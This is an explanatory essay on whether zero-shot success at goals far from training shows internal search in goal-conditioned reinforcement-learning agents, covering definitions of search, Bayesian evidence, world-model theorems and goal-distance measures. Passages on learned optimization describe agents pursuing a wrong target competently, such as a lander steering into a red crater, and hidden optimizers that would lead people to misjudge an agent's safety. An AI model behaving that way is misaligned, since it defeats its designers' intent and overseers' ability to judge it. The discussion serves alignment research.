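# Success on goals far outside training as a test for internal search in goal-conditioned agents

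## Goal-conditioned agents, search and learned heuristics

A goal-conditioned agent is an artificial agent that receives a description of its goal as an input, along with its observations. When the description changes, the same agent pursues a different goal without retraining. Researchers mostly train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to take the actions that led to more reward.

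Because the goal is an input, an experimenter can give the agent one that never came up in training. Sometimes the agent still succeeds. It may have worked out a plan for the new goal on the spot, or it may have relied on heuristics it learned from the training goals. AI alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend, disagree about which to expect from a trained neural network.

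### A goal as an input

A player in a simulated world might be told to bring a yellow cube to the blue floor, a goal much like those in XLand, a family of generated worlds that DeepMind built for training agents. The player's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. With a single task, the policy depends only on the situation s and is written π(s). A goal-conditioned policy also takes the goal g as input and is written π(s, g). *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) gives the example of a closed maze in which any position can be the goal. The designer appends the numbers describing the target position to the agent's observation and feeds both to the network.

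Each goal g also needs its own reward function, written r_g in *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017). In that paper's set-up, each training episode begins with a randomly drawn starting state and goal. The goal stays fixed until the episode ends, and the agent receives it along with the current state at every step. For the cube, r_g might be 1 when the cube rests on the named floor and 0 otherwise. Rewards this sparse are common in the field, according to *Universal Value Density Estimation for Imitation Learning and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020). *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview, defines a goal as a triple: the goal vector, its reward function, and a continuation function with values between 0 and 1 that sets the timescale for achieving the goal.

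Earlier systems kept a separate policy or value function for each goal (a value function estimates how much reward the agent can expect from a given state). In 2015 Schaul and colleagues replaced these with the universal value function approximator, a single network that takes both the state and the goal as input. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that these networks transfer what they learn between goals and generalize well to new ones. The same survey credits much of the recent interest in the field to hindsight learning. If the player aims for the blue floor but drops the cube on the green one, the training procedure can relabel the recording as a success for green and learn from it. A tester has to watch for this, because an agent can train on goals that nobody assigned to it.

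Suppose the designers train the player on red, blue and green floors but withhold purple. Purple is then a held-out goal, and the test on it is zero-shot if the player gets no further training or practice attempts first. A held-out goal can still be easy. If the network receives each colour as amounts of red, green and blue, purple lies between red and blue, which the player knows well, so success on purple would be unsurprising.

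### Two ways to move a cube

Put the player on a ledge with the cube. The purple floor is below, and a ramp leads down some way off.

Internal search is computation inside the agent, at decision time, that forms candidate plans for the given goal and selects among them by their predicted consequences. A player with internal search would represent, in some form, both carrying the cube down the ramp and shoving it over the edge, predict where the cube would end up in each case, and pick the plan that leaves it on purple. Internal search is general if the same machinery works for a wide range of goals supplied as input, including goals the agent never trained on.

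A player without search could complete the same errand using learned heuristics. A learned heuristic is a mapping from situation and goal to action that training fixes and the agent applies without comparing plans. Examples would be "if the named object is not in hand, approach it" and "at a drop, turn towards the nearest ramp", though a network would not store them as English rules. An amortized policy chooses every action this way. Training does the computation needed to find good actions, and the agent reuses the result each time it acts by evaluating the learned mapping.

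With the ramp in place, the searching player and the heuristic player behave the same way, since each fetches the cube and takes the ramp. Without the ramp, the searching player pushes the cube off the ledge if it can predict how cubes fall, while the heuristic player may pace where the ramp used to be. But this test isn't conclusive, because the heuristic player may have learned to push things off ledges in an unrelated training task, and a searching player with a poor grasp of falling objects would also pace.

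### What counts as search

John Wentworth's *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), an essay on the alignment forum LessWrong, defines a general-purpose search process as one that takes in a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. The process need not solve every conceivable problem, which would be computationally hopeless. It also need not list possible actions and score each one, which is what many people imagine when they hear "search". Wentworth calls that method "babble and prune" and argues that efficient search rarely works that way. One checks that the process is doing its job by evaluating consequences, but Wentworth leaves open how much of that evaluation happens inside the process.

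His everyday example is a trip to the grocery store. Someone with a full calendar starts by finding a free slot, because time is the tight constraint, rather than imagining a hundred complete trips and ranking them. They can choose the store later because there are plenty. They need to take the frozen food straight home, which favours going at the end of the day. Each step rules out many plans that the person never has to consider individually.

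A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, gets from Los Angeles to Seattle by solving smaller problems, such as the route to Sacramento, and uses a heuristic to choose which of them to work on. One way to produce a heuristic is to drop some of the problem's constraints. If a maze had no walls, the shortest path through it would be a straight line, and the length of that line is a rough guide to which corridors are worth exploring. Wentworth calls this problem relaxation and uses it to explain how search can be both general and efficient, because the agent can generate a heuristic for a new problem instead of having to learn one in advance.

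Others find the definition too loose. Ivan Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, reserves the word "search" for a process that evaluates several candidates and returns the best. The more candidates a process evaluates, the more search-like he considers it. His counterexamples are a thermostat and Gauss-Jordan elimination, which solves systems of equations directly and never considers a wrong answer. A commenter on Vendrov's post complained that Wentworth's wording would count lookup tables as search. Wentworth replied that it excludes methods specific to a small number of problems. That rules out a small table, but not obviously an enormous one.

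The disagreement over definitions matters when testing an agent. Wentworth's definition concerns inputs and outputs, so an experimenter can do much to check it by giving the agent a variety of goals. That the agent compares candidate plans is a further claim about its internal process, and an agent could satisfy Wentworth's definition over a broad range of goals without comparing any. An agent that does compare candidates may consider only a few, and these may be parts of plans, as when the shopper weighs one free slot against another. Nobody has a precise account of what this comparison would look like in a trained network. *Searching for Search* (2022) acknowledges that it is unclear what "search" is beyond the familiar algorithms.

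### Direct and amortized optimization

*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, by a researcher who posts as Beren, applies a related distinction from statistics to AI safety. A direct optimizer computes a good response to each new situation when it encounters it. Beren's classic example is Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind strong Go programs, which builds a tree of possible moves from the current position, picks a move, and builds a new tree at the next turn. An amortized optimizer learns a function from problems to solutions beforehand, then applies it to new problems.

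For the player and the cube, the contrast comes down to what gets optimized and when. Write M(s, p) for the outcome that the agent predicts if it follows plan p from situation s. Direct optimization looks for

p* = argmax over p of r_g(M(s, p))

and does so afresh for each situation and goal. Amortized optimization looks for network weights θ instead:

θ* = argmax over θ of the average total reward of π_θ(s, g), over the situations and goals in training

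After training, the player no longer maximizes. It computes π_θ(s, g) and moves, which can save a great deal of computation. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, reports gains of many orders of magnitude over traditional methods when similar problems keep recurring.

The computation saved by amortization depends on how closely new problems resemble those in training. Beren argues that with unlimited computing power, a direct optimizer would find the best solution to its current problem, while an amortized one would only get better at modelling the solutions in its training data. To play chess, a direct optimizer needs the rules and a lot of computation, whereas an amortized player would have to train on millions of games. A direct optimizer's behaviour can therefore depart arbitrarily far from anything it did before, but an amortized agent facing unfamiliar problems is only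 as good as its network's ability to generalize. Beren thinks current networks almost certainly cannot generalize accurately to problems arbitrarily far from their training.

This argument is the main theoretical reason to take success on faraway goals as a sign of search, but Beren offers no experiment for it. Because the claim is about goals "arbitrarily far" away, a network might fail at some great distance and still cope with every goal that a given experimenter tries.

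### Mixtures

Most real systems combine search with learned heuristics. Beren points out that planning methods in reinforcement learning almost always use some amortization. A learned policy suggests promising moves for the planner to start from, and a learned value function estimates how good a position is, so the planner can stop before the end of the game. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, uses both. Experiments in cognitive science suggest that people also combine the two approaches, relying on habit in familiar tasks and planning when a task is new and they have the energy for it.

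When an agent combines heuristics with search, it can be hard to tell how much each contributes to its success. If heuristics generate ten excellent plans and search picks the best one, most of the success comes from generating those ten. A commenter made roughly this point under Wentworth's earlier essay, *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. Vendrov would hesitate to call such a system very search-like.

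A policy can also learn to plan without its designers building in a planner. Beren thinks training an amortized policy could produce a direct optimizer inside the network, because for some problems the most reliable way to output the right answer is to work it out. He doubts that a powerful optimizer would fit into a single pass through a network with a fixed number of steps, but finds one more plausible where the output of one pass feeds into the next. Vendrov is sceptical of inner search in general, but makes an exception for environments such as randomized mazes, which have few regularities for a heuristic to exploit. So the player might look two or three moves ahead near a ledge and use heuristics everywhere else. The policy network in AlphaZero, DeepMind's later game-playing program, learns to imitate the results of a tree search, and Vendrov says he is confused about how to classify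 that network when it plays without the search.

An agent's search can also be specialized to a narrow range of goals. The chess engine Stockfish searches, but another commenter on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* observed that its heuristics are all about winning. They would be little use if the goal were to end up with as many pawns as possible. Wentworth expects most heuristics to carry over between goals better than this, because they tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. For example, straight-line distance helps in planning a road trip between nearly any two towns. He may well be right about roads and ramps even if chess is different. If so, a player that knows its environment thoroughly has useful heuristics for many goals it never trained on, whether or not it searches.

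### Why the answer matters

Wentworth calls the key property of general search "retargetable", meaning that a system given a different goal can apply all its competence to that one. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* he proposes using this property by finding the search process inside a network and setting its target directly. The same property makes mistakes in the target dangerous, and he warns that if a superintelligent system were aimed at a slightly wrong target, there would be no chance to correct the error. On a small scale, a player with general search that receives the wrong floor colour will competently deliver the cube to the wrong floor.

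An amortized policy is more likely to fail when given an unfamiliar goal. Beren expects such agents to stay close to their past behaviour and show fewer sudden jumps in ability, and he thinks they are likely much safer overall. He still considers misgeneralization, where the network wrongly extends what it learned, their main risk. He also notes that if a direct optimizer had formed unnoticed inside such an agent, people would overestimate the agent's safety and underestimate its abilities.

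Theoretical arguments have not settled which kind of agent training produces. Wentworth argues that training favours compact solutions, and that one reusable search procedure is more compact than many special cases. Vendrov answers that a network has a fixed amount of computation, so using some for search leaves less for improving the policy. After reading Wentworth's essay, he wrote that it had moved him substantially towards expecting something like A* inside trained networks, though he still rejected the argument from compactness. Neither based his views on measurements of a goal-conditioned agent.

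The test is to give a goal-conditioned agent a distant goal zero-shot. A distant goal is a held-out goal that is far from every training goal on a stated measure of distance. If the agent succeeds where learned heuristics should fail, that is evidence that it searches.

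## What success on a distant goal can and cannot show

If the player delivers the cube to a purple floor that lay far outside its training, its success is evidence of search only to the extent that players without search would have failed. If almost any well-trained player would have succeeded, with or without search, the experimenter has learned little about how this one did it.

### How much a pass is worth

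Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns this into arithmetic:

P(search | pass) = P(pass | search) × P(search) / P(pass)

P(pass) adds up both ways of passing:

P(pass) = P(pass | search) × P(search) + P(pass | no search) × P(no search)

As an illustration, an experimenter might start with a 0.3 probability that the agent searches, and expect a searching agent to pass 90% of the time. If agents without search pass 60% of the time, the probability that the agent searches and passes is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and the probability that it lacks search and passes is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. A pass then raises the probability of search from 0.3 to 0.27/0.69, or about 0.39. If agents without search pass only 10% of the time, the second probability falls to 0.07, and a pass raises the probability of search to 0.27/0.34, or about 0.79.

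The agent did the same thing in both cases. Only the experimenter's estimate of how often non-searchers would succeed changed, and most of the argument about such tests is about that estimate. A higher success rate for searchers matters little by comparison. If non-searchers succeed 60% of the time, then even if searchers never failed, success would raise the probability that the agent searches to only 0.42.

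Testing on more goals may also add little evidence. If a searcher passes each goal 90% of the time and a non-searcher 60%, each pass multiplies the odds that the agent is a searcher by 1.5. Ten independent passes would multiply the odds by about 58 and raise the probability from 0.3 to 0.96. But the passes are independent only if passing one goal makes a non-searcher no more likely to pass the next. If a single heuristic handles all ten floors, ten passes provide little more evidence than one.

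Nobody can list the non-searching agents that a given training run might have produced, so the 60% or 10% has to be a judgement, though running comparator agents known not to search might help. The relevant non-searchers are those that did about as well in training as the agent under test. A badly trained agent would fail on red as well as purple, and counting it would make a pass look like stronger evidence of search than it is.

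### The case for inferring search

The simplest reason to expect agents that don't search to fail is that they could not have stored enough answers. Suppose a world has 20 states and a goal is a pair of states to visit in order. That makes 400 goals, and a table could easily hold an answer for each. Now let a goal be any collection of these pairs, achieved when the agent completes one of them. There are 2^400 such goals, or roughly 10^120, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) works with a richer class of either-or goals and notes that their number grows doubly exponentially with the length of the sequences in them. No agent can store answers for more than a tiny fraction of these goals, so one that succeeds on goals drawn at random from the whole set must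 be using a more general method than looking up stored answers.

A second argument is that training on varied problems tends to produce agents that search. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), the paper behind much of this debate, makes the case with a toy model. It measures optimization in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidate policies. Suppose that training can supply P bits in total, and that the agent will face N different situations, each needing a completely different policy. Let x be the number of bits that the agent supplies itself at decision time, and f(x) the number that training must spend to build an agent capable of this. Each situation then gets

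(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits of optimization. Training has to spread its leftover effort over all N situations, whereas the agent can put its whole x into the one it is facing.

Suppose one more bit of search at decision time takes 50 bits of training. With 10 situations, training could instead use those 50 bits to improve the agent's heuristics by 5 bits in each, which is more than the one bit gained from search. Search is much better with 1,000 situations, where the same 50 bits would improve the heuristics by only 0.05 bits in each. The paper finds the same pattern in biology. Evolution's optimization is spread over a huge range of environments, so the policies it tunes directly, such as those of plants, stay simple. Animals with nervous systems can do some of the optimizing themselves, using what they see around them.

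In a comment on Wentworth's essay about general-purpose search, Thane Ruthenis added that agents in the real world keep encountering situations for which they could not have memorized even a nearly correct response. If failure is fatal, this directly favors general methods, in addition to any preference for compact ones. Wentworth agreed that the point was important and that his essay had left it out.

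The toy model and Ruthenis's comment are about what training tends to produce, so they are reasons to start above 0.3, but they don't show how often an agent without search would pass. There are also reasons to start lower. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* points out that training improves a network in small steps, and a search algorithm may bring no benefit until much of it is in place. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, can also perform only a limited number of steps in a single pass, as Beren pointed out. *Searching for Search* adds that their layers don't share weights, so a network that needs to evaluate plans at several points has to learn the evaluation separately at each one.

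### Heuristics that recombine

The argument from numbers is much weaker than it seems, even with 10^120 goals. In the world with 20 states, a player could use a table with one entry for each combination of current state and target state, 400 entries in all. Each entry gives a good action for getting from the current state to the target. When the goal is a pair of states, the player heads for one and then the other. When the goal offers a choice of pairs, the player takes the first pair in the description. As long as the player can get from any state to any other and has no deadline, it will achieve all 10^120 goals without ever comparing two plans.

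So an agent could still be using a table of parts even if we have ruled out a table of whole answers. The 400-entry player would struggle if the parts interfered with each other, for example if visiting one state closed off another, or if there was time to finish only one of the available pairs. Including such goals in a test matters far more than including many goals.

The toy model has the same weakness. It assumes every situation needs a completely different policy, and the paper admits N is vague, because one can divide an environment into situations at several levels. A thousand floor plans built from the same ramps and ledges might count as a thousand situations or as a handful. If they count as a handful, tuning heuristics may be the better option after all.

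*Malign generalization without internal search*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a very simple agent of this kind. Like a switch statement in a computer program, it checks which of several listed conditions holds and performs the action paired with that condition. The example is a lunar lander trained with a landing pad that was always red. If red ground lies to the left, the lander fires its left thruster at 45% and its right at 50%. If red ground lies to the right, it swaps the two figures, and if red ground is directly below, it sets both to 35%. When the pad is blue and a nearby crater is red, the lander steers competently into the crater.

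The post is about safety, and its point is that an agent can pursue the wrong thing competently without searching. But the lander also suggests a useful alternative to search as an explanation for success on unfamiliar goals. Suppose the colour of the pad were an input, and the rules referred to "ground of the named colour" instead of red. The same three rules would then land the craft on purple, orange or any other colour it could recognize. A heuristic that takes the goal as an input works for every goal it can accept, and a goal-conditioned agent trains on the kind of varied goals that would teach it such a heuristic.

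The post argues that such an agent could become highly competent, because the switch can call subroutines of any complexity, including ones that prove theorems or compute the fastest route to Paris. A commenter objected that computing the fastest route sounds like search. The post does allow subroutines that search. That suits its own purpose but not the purpose here, because an agent that runs a route-finder at decision time has internal search, whatever decides when to run it. Only a switch agent with no searching subroutines is an alternative to internal search, and the post gives no example more impressive than the lander.

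The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger replied that capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk still seemed to him to need optimization, though he was "pretty uncertain". The commenter who had objected about the route to Paris allowed that a sufficiently large look-up table could do without search in principle, but doubted that it could compete with agents that search as much as humans do. If bundles of heuristics worked equally well, why did humans evolve to search? (The commenter later withdrew the comment, having taken the post to exclude search altogether.)

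Vendrov answered a similar question under *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*. He thinks humans outdo other species mainly because language and imitation let them pool knowledge, not because individuals are especially good at searching. He also said that AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, is superhuman in a very complex domain but "very likely" doesn't evaluate many possibilities before it acts. He makes it fairly clear that this is a guess about what happens inside the network.

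Heuristics that carry over between goals also help an agent without search, and Wentworth expects most heuristics to carry over. *Searching for Search* gives the example of a long-distance trip, which will probably involve booking a flight and getting to the airport whatever the destination.

The same essay suggests that transformers might be nothing but "a giant bag of heuristics". According to the essay, success at problems that seem to require looking ahead, such as chess, makes search somewhat more credible, but researchers will eventually have to look inside the network. *Searching for Searching for Search* concludes that looking for search there is so conceptually fraught that it may not be worth pursuing.

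Success on a distant goal is therefore evidence of internal search, but its strength is uncertain. Experimenters can reasonably use the 10% figure if they can show that the goal does not split into parts the agent already handles. If they can show only that the goal is new, or that it comes from an astronomically large set, they should assume a figure closer to 60%.

### What a capable agent must know about its world

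An agent that compares plans by their consequences needs a way to predict those consequences. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for many kinds of predictor, including learned simulators and generative video models. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define the term more narrowly as an estimate, with bounded error, of P(s′ | s, a), the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. They prove that any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned such a model.

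The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its transition probabilities stay the same over time, and that some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and never acts at random. Each subgoal is to reach certain states, or take certain actions in them, immediately, at the next step or eventually. A goal is a sequence of subgoals or a choice between such sequences, and its depth n is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

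The failure rate δ limits how far the agent may fall short of the best possible agent. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. If δ = 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

Richens and colleagues then extract the model by, in effect, offering the agent bets. Suppose that a push from the ledge lands the cube on purple 70% of the time, and that the player can always fetch the cube and push it again. The experimenter gives the player a goal with two alternatives:

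- press the left button, then make 100 pushes of which at most k land on purple;
- press the right button, then make 100 pushes of which more than k land on purple.

The player can't affect how a push turns out, so it does best by choosing the more likely alternative, and the button it presses reveals its choice. When k is 50, a good player presses the right button, because more than 50 successes are almost certain. When k is 90, it presses the left. If the experimenter raises k one step at a time, the best choice switches from right to left at 70, which gives an estimate of 70/100. By repeating this for every state, action and outcome, the experimenter gets the whole model without looking inside the agent.

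An imperfect player may switch too early or too late. The theorem limits how far off the estimate P̂ can be from the true probability P:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the cube, with P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.22 if the player is competent up to depth 11, 0.07 up to depth 101, and 0.02 up to depth 1,001. Even if δ is 0.9, so that the player only needs to achieve a tenth of the best possible success rate, the error is at most 0.06 if it does so up to depth 1,001.

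The bound is much less informative about rare events. If a push makes the cube bounce onto a high shelf once in a thousand times, then at depth 101 with δ = 0.1 the error could be nearly 0.005, almost five times the true probability. The player might not know that the bounce can happen, and would then fail at a distant goal that depended on it.

Richens and colleagues also prove that the result requires goals with more than one step. No procedure can recover even a rough estimate of the probabilities from an agent that is optimal only at goals it must reach immediately after its first action.

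They tried the extraction on agents trained in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents badly violated the theorem's assumption, failing completely on some goals at every depth. The extracted model was still accurate on average, and its error shrank with goal depth n roughly as 1/√n, about the rate expected from the theorem. Cifuentes has since extended the theorem to agents that sometimes act at random and to partially observed environments. He also shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough, with at most two alternative sequences in each. An agent that randomizes must still learn about its environment, though the model extracted from it is less accurate.

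Richens and colleagues prove that a capable agent's policy encodes a world model. They explicitly don't conclude that the agent must plan with this model, because their theorem leaves open whether the agent uses it at all.

Suppose somebody calculates the best button for each value of k and writes the answers in a table. A player that looks up the answers would press the right-hand button up to k = 69 and the left-hand button from k = 70 on, so the experimenter could extract 0.7 from its choices just as before. The table encodes the probability, but the player predicts nothing when it acts. All the calculation happens either before the player starts or afterwards, in the experimenter's analysis.

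The theorem holds whatever the agent's architecture and training, so it applies to both explicit planners and amortized policies and gives no grounds for lowering the non-searchers' pass rate from 60% to 10%. If an agent meets the theorem's conditions, though, a sceptic can't argue against search by claiming that the agent lacks the knowledge to plan because it was trained without an explicit model. With an accurate model, an agent could in principle find a good policy for any well-defined goal. But it could also use quick heuristics and similarity to familiar tasks, as Richens and colleagues observe that people often do.

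Success on a few distant goals also does not establish the theorem's conditions. The proof needs competence on only a small set of goals, but they are specific either-or goals like the bets above, and success on floors of new colours does not show competence on them.

### Why a searching agent can fail

Planners can fail badly at goals that look easy. In *Dueling World Models*, Li, Fei and colleagues (2026) built a planner for a 13-by-13 grid divided into four rooms. A network encodes what the agent sees, and a model predicts how the encoding will change after each action. To choose an action, the agent simulates several sequences of actions and looks for one that ends at the goal. We know the agent searches because its designers programmed it to.

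The planner's success rate was 0.00. The researchers traced this to the training data, 200,000 recorded steps from episodes that ended as soon as the agent touched the goal, so no recorded step started from the goal cell. When they decoded positions from the trained encoder, the goal cell was 10.5 cells from its true position, while every other cell was within about 0.005 of a cell. None of the planner's simulated routes could end at the goal because the goal's encoded position was wrong.

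None of the usual checks revealed the fault. The model's predictions and position readings were excellent, but the researchers had measured them on data like the training data, which did not include the goal cell. They then let the agent that collected the data walk through the goal instead of stopping there, and trained again. Success rose to 1.00 in both versions of the model and in every repetition, while the results of the usual checks did not change.

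This result complicates tests that use distant goals, because a distant goal may well involve a state the agent has never been in. An experimenter who knew only the first score could reasonably have concluded that the agent couldn't plan.

Li and colleagues describe another way a planner can fail. They added cells to the grid that moved independently of the agent's actions. With 30 of these cells, the difference between the model's predictions for different actions fell from about 1.28 to about 0.002 on their measure. The model was predicting almost nothing but the distractions. Its training score kept improving while the standard version of the planner became much worse at reaching goals, as one would expect when the model predicts nearly the same result for every action.

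Wentworth separates planning from the other things a general problem-solver has to do, which include gathering information, building a model of the situation and carrying out the plan. A failure in any of these can look like a failure to search. Back on the ledge, a player with perfectly good search might still leave the cube off the purple floor for any of these reasons:

- Perception: it takes the purple floor for a blue one in poor light.
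- Reading the goal: the word "purple" never appeared in training, so the network cannot connect it to the colour.
- Information: the floor is behind a wall and the player never looked there.
- Prediction: it has never seen a cube fall and expects it to stay in mid-air.
- Motor skill: it chooses the right push but clips a railing with the cube.

Problems like these lower the pass rate of searching agents, which makes both a failure and a pass weaker evidence. Suppose the probability that an agent searches starts at 0.3, and non-searchers pass 10% of the time. If searchers pass 90% of the time, a failure lowers the probability of search to about 0.05 and a pass raises it to 0.79. If these problems reduce the searchers' pass rate to 30%, a failure lowers the probability only to 0.25 and a pass raises it only to 0.56.

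An experimenter can check for some of these problems separately. Asking the player to walk to the purple floor without the cube tests whether it can see the floor and understand the word. Asking it to push the cube from the same ledge onto a red floor tests its aim. If it does both but still fails to deliver the cube to purple, poor perception and poor aim are no longer good explanations, and the failure is stronger evidence against search. The experimenter can also test an explicit planner with the same perception and training data. If the planner also scores 0.00, as the four-room planner did, the trained agent's failure gives no reason to doubt that it searches.

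## How to measure distance from the training goals

*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises tests that scatter goals at random over a map and only make sure that no test goal appeared in training. Its example is an agent trained to walk to the black squares of a chessboard and then tested on the white ones. Every test goal is held out, but none is far from the training goals, because every white square borders a black one. An agent without search could do well by treating each white square much like its neighbours.

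A distant goal has to be far from the training goals as well as absent from them. If d(g, g′) measures the distance between two goals, a natural way to measure how far a new goal g lies from the whole training set is to take its nearest member:

D(g) = min over training goals gᵢ of d(g, gᵢ)

The average distance from the test goal to the training goals would be misleading. If a player trained on 999 very different goals and one near-copy of the test goal, the average would be large, but the player may have learned everything it needs from the near-copy.

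*Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to measure distance from the nearest training task. It proves that a trained agent's loss on a new task is at most its training loss plus a term that shrinks to zero as the nearest training task gets closer. The proof assumes that tasks a small distance apart have similar rewards and transition probabilities in every situation. The bound holds whether or not the agent searches, so we should expect any well-trained agent to succeed on nearby goals. The bound is much less useful for distant goals, where it allows a large loss but doesn't imply one.

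All of this depends on the choice of d, and the available measures disagree even about simple goals.

### Difference in what is rewarded

Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, the paper that introduced XLand, define a distance between goals by comparing when they pay. An XLand goal consists of predicates, statements about the world that are true or false in each state, such as "the purple sphere is near the player". The designers build predicates from four relations (near, on, seeing and holding) and join them with "and", "or" and "not". A predicate state is one combination of true and false across all the predicates. The distance between two goals is the share of attainable predicate states in which exactly one of them pays:

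d(g, g′) = (number of attainable predicate states where r_g ≠ r_g′) / (number of attainable predicate states)

If every combination is attainable, only the predicates in the two goals affect the result, so we can work out small cases by hand.

The goals "the player is near the yellow sphere" and "the player is near the purple sphere" have four possible combinations: near both, near yellow only, near purple only, and near neither. Exactly one goal is satisfied in two of the four, so the distance is 0.5. Yet both goals require the same skill, and Stooke and colleagues themselves expect colour to have a negligible effect on difficulty. "The player is holding the black pyramid" is also 0.5 from "the player is near the yellow sphere", as is any other unrelated goal with one predicate, so the measure doesn't distinguish a change of colour from a change of task.

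Goals that require more predicates are closer together under this measure. Suppose each of two goals requires three predicates, with none in common. Of the 64 combinations, each goal is satisfied in 8 and both are satisfied in 1, so exactly one is satisfied in 14. The distance is 14/64, or about 0.22, which is less than half the distance between goals for two different colours of sphere.

Small distances can mislead too, because two goals that differ in few states can require different behaviour. Suppose the goal "the black cube and the yellow cube are both near the purple cube" gains the condition "the black and yellow cubes are not near each other". The three predicates now have eight combinations of truth values. The original goal is satisfied in two of them and the stricter goal in one, so they differ in 1 state out of 8, a distance of 0.125. In XLand, "near" means at most a metre apart.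 A player can achieve the original goal by pushing all three cubes together, but the stricter goal takes more careful placement. The black and yellow cubes must be on different sides of the purple one, each within a metre of it and more than a metre from each other.

The distance can be zero even when the required behaviour changes completely. "The cube is on the purple floor" is the same goal whether or not a ramp leads down from the ledge, but without the ramp the player has to push the cube over the edge. Stooke and colleagues describe a similar case where a player earns reward for being near a purple sphere. The player can stand still if it starts beside the sphere, but it has to explore if the sphere is out of sight, and it may have to intercept the sphere if it is rolling.

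Adding a measure of distance between worlds runs into the same problem. Stooke and colleagues compare the heights of two worlds tile by tile, on a scale from 0 to 1, and take the square root of the summed squared differences. Two worlds of nine by nine tiles can be 9 apart. If a ramp counts as half a floor, as in their appendix, flattening one ramp moves a world by only 0.1, even if it was the only way up. Stooke and colleagues also compare the lengths of the shortest paths between tiles, which should reveal a missing ramp much better.

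The problem with colours is easier to fix. The experimenter can recolour one goal in every consistent way, measure the distance each time, and keep the smallest, which makes the distance between the two sphere goals 0. Someone still has to decide which changes are irrelevant. Changing a yellow sphere to purple should not matter, but changing it to a cube may, because spheres roll.

According to the appendix, XLand's rule for holding out games rejects a training game only if it is identical to a test or validation game, possibly after recolouring. This guarantees that test goals are held out, but a test game may still differ from a training game by a single predicate. The main text mentions keeping the validation games more than "a certain distance" from the test games, but the appendix doesn't specify that distance.

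### Novelty of combination

A goal can also be new because it combines familiar parts in an unfamiliar way. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli et al., 2019) introduces a measure of this for questions that a network translates into database queries. It calls the parts atoms and the combinations compounds. For example, a network might train on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", then be tested on "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" and "Who produced Inception?", which combine the same atoms into new compounds.

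Let p_k be the share of training items with compound k, and q_k its share in the test. The measure uses the Chernoff coefficient, which gives the overlap between two distributions on a scale from 0 to 1:

C_α(P‖Q) = Σ_k p_k^α × q_k^(1−α)

Compound divergence is 1 − C_0.1, computed on compounds, and atom divergence is 1 − C_0.5, computed on atoms. Both are 0 when training and test match exactly and 1 when they have nothing in common. A good test of new combinations has high compound divergence and low atom divergence. Keysers and colleagues keep atom divergence to at most 0.02. They weight the compounds to avoid counting overlapping ones twice, but we can leave out this weighting in the following example.

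Suppose a player trains equally often on "hold the cube" and "stand near the sphere", and the test consists of "hold the sphere" and "stand near the cube". Each atom is as common in the test as in training, so atom divergence is 0. No compound appears in both, so compound divergence is 1. Now suppose the two test goals slip into training, at 1% of the training goals each. Compound divergence drops to

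1 − 2 × (0.01^0.1 × 0.5^0.9) ≈ 0.32

With α = 0.5 it would still be 0.86. Keysers and colleagues chose 0.1 because whether a compound occurs in training matters more than how often it occurs. This choice makes the measure very sensitive to leaks. Even if the two test goals together made up only one training goal in a million, compound divergence would fall from 1 to 0.75.

Keysers and colleagues found that accuracy fell as compound divergence rose in three kinds of network. Compound divergence predicted accuracy with an R² between 0.81 and 0.88 (1 would be a perfect fit), compared with 0.11 to 0.22 for differences in length between training and test items. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) found the opposite relation in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*. They kept the test fixed and added new invented verbs and sentence structures to the training set, holding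 its size roughly constant. Accuracy on a withheld verb or structure rose from about 0–3% to between 60% and 90%. Compound divergence rose with accuracy, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.96.

The two results are compatible. Keysers and colleagues increased divergence by putting more unfamiliar combinations in the test, while Moisio and colleagues increased it by making training more varied. Extra variety moves the training distribution away from the fixed test, but it also gives the network more examples of the general pattern. Moisio and colleagues conclude that the notion of divergence is "too vague" to serve as a general method. It still seems reasonable to use divergence to rank test goals for a single trained agent, but it should not be used to argue that one agent passed a harder test than another when their training sets differed.

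The requirement on atoms also varies. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) uses the same formula for compounds but requires only that every atom appear at least once in training. This may be too little for a goal-conditioned agent. An agent that saw the word "purple" in only one of a million training goals may fail at a new goal containing it because it doesn't understand the word, even if it can plan well.

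A test goal can also be too novel. As Moisio and colleagues recount, Geiger and colleagues argued in 2019 that a test is fair only if training included each function with every kind of argument it will receive. Moisio and colleagues consider this too strict, and their networks reached 92% on one task that violates it. But there must be some limit, because if no training goal contained the word "unless", nothing in training would determine what a goal containing it means.

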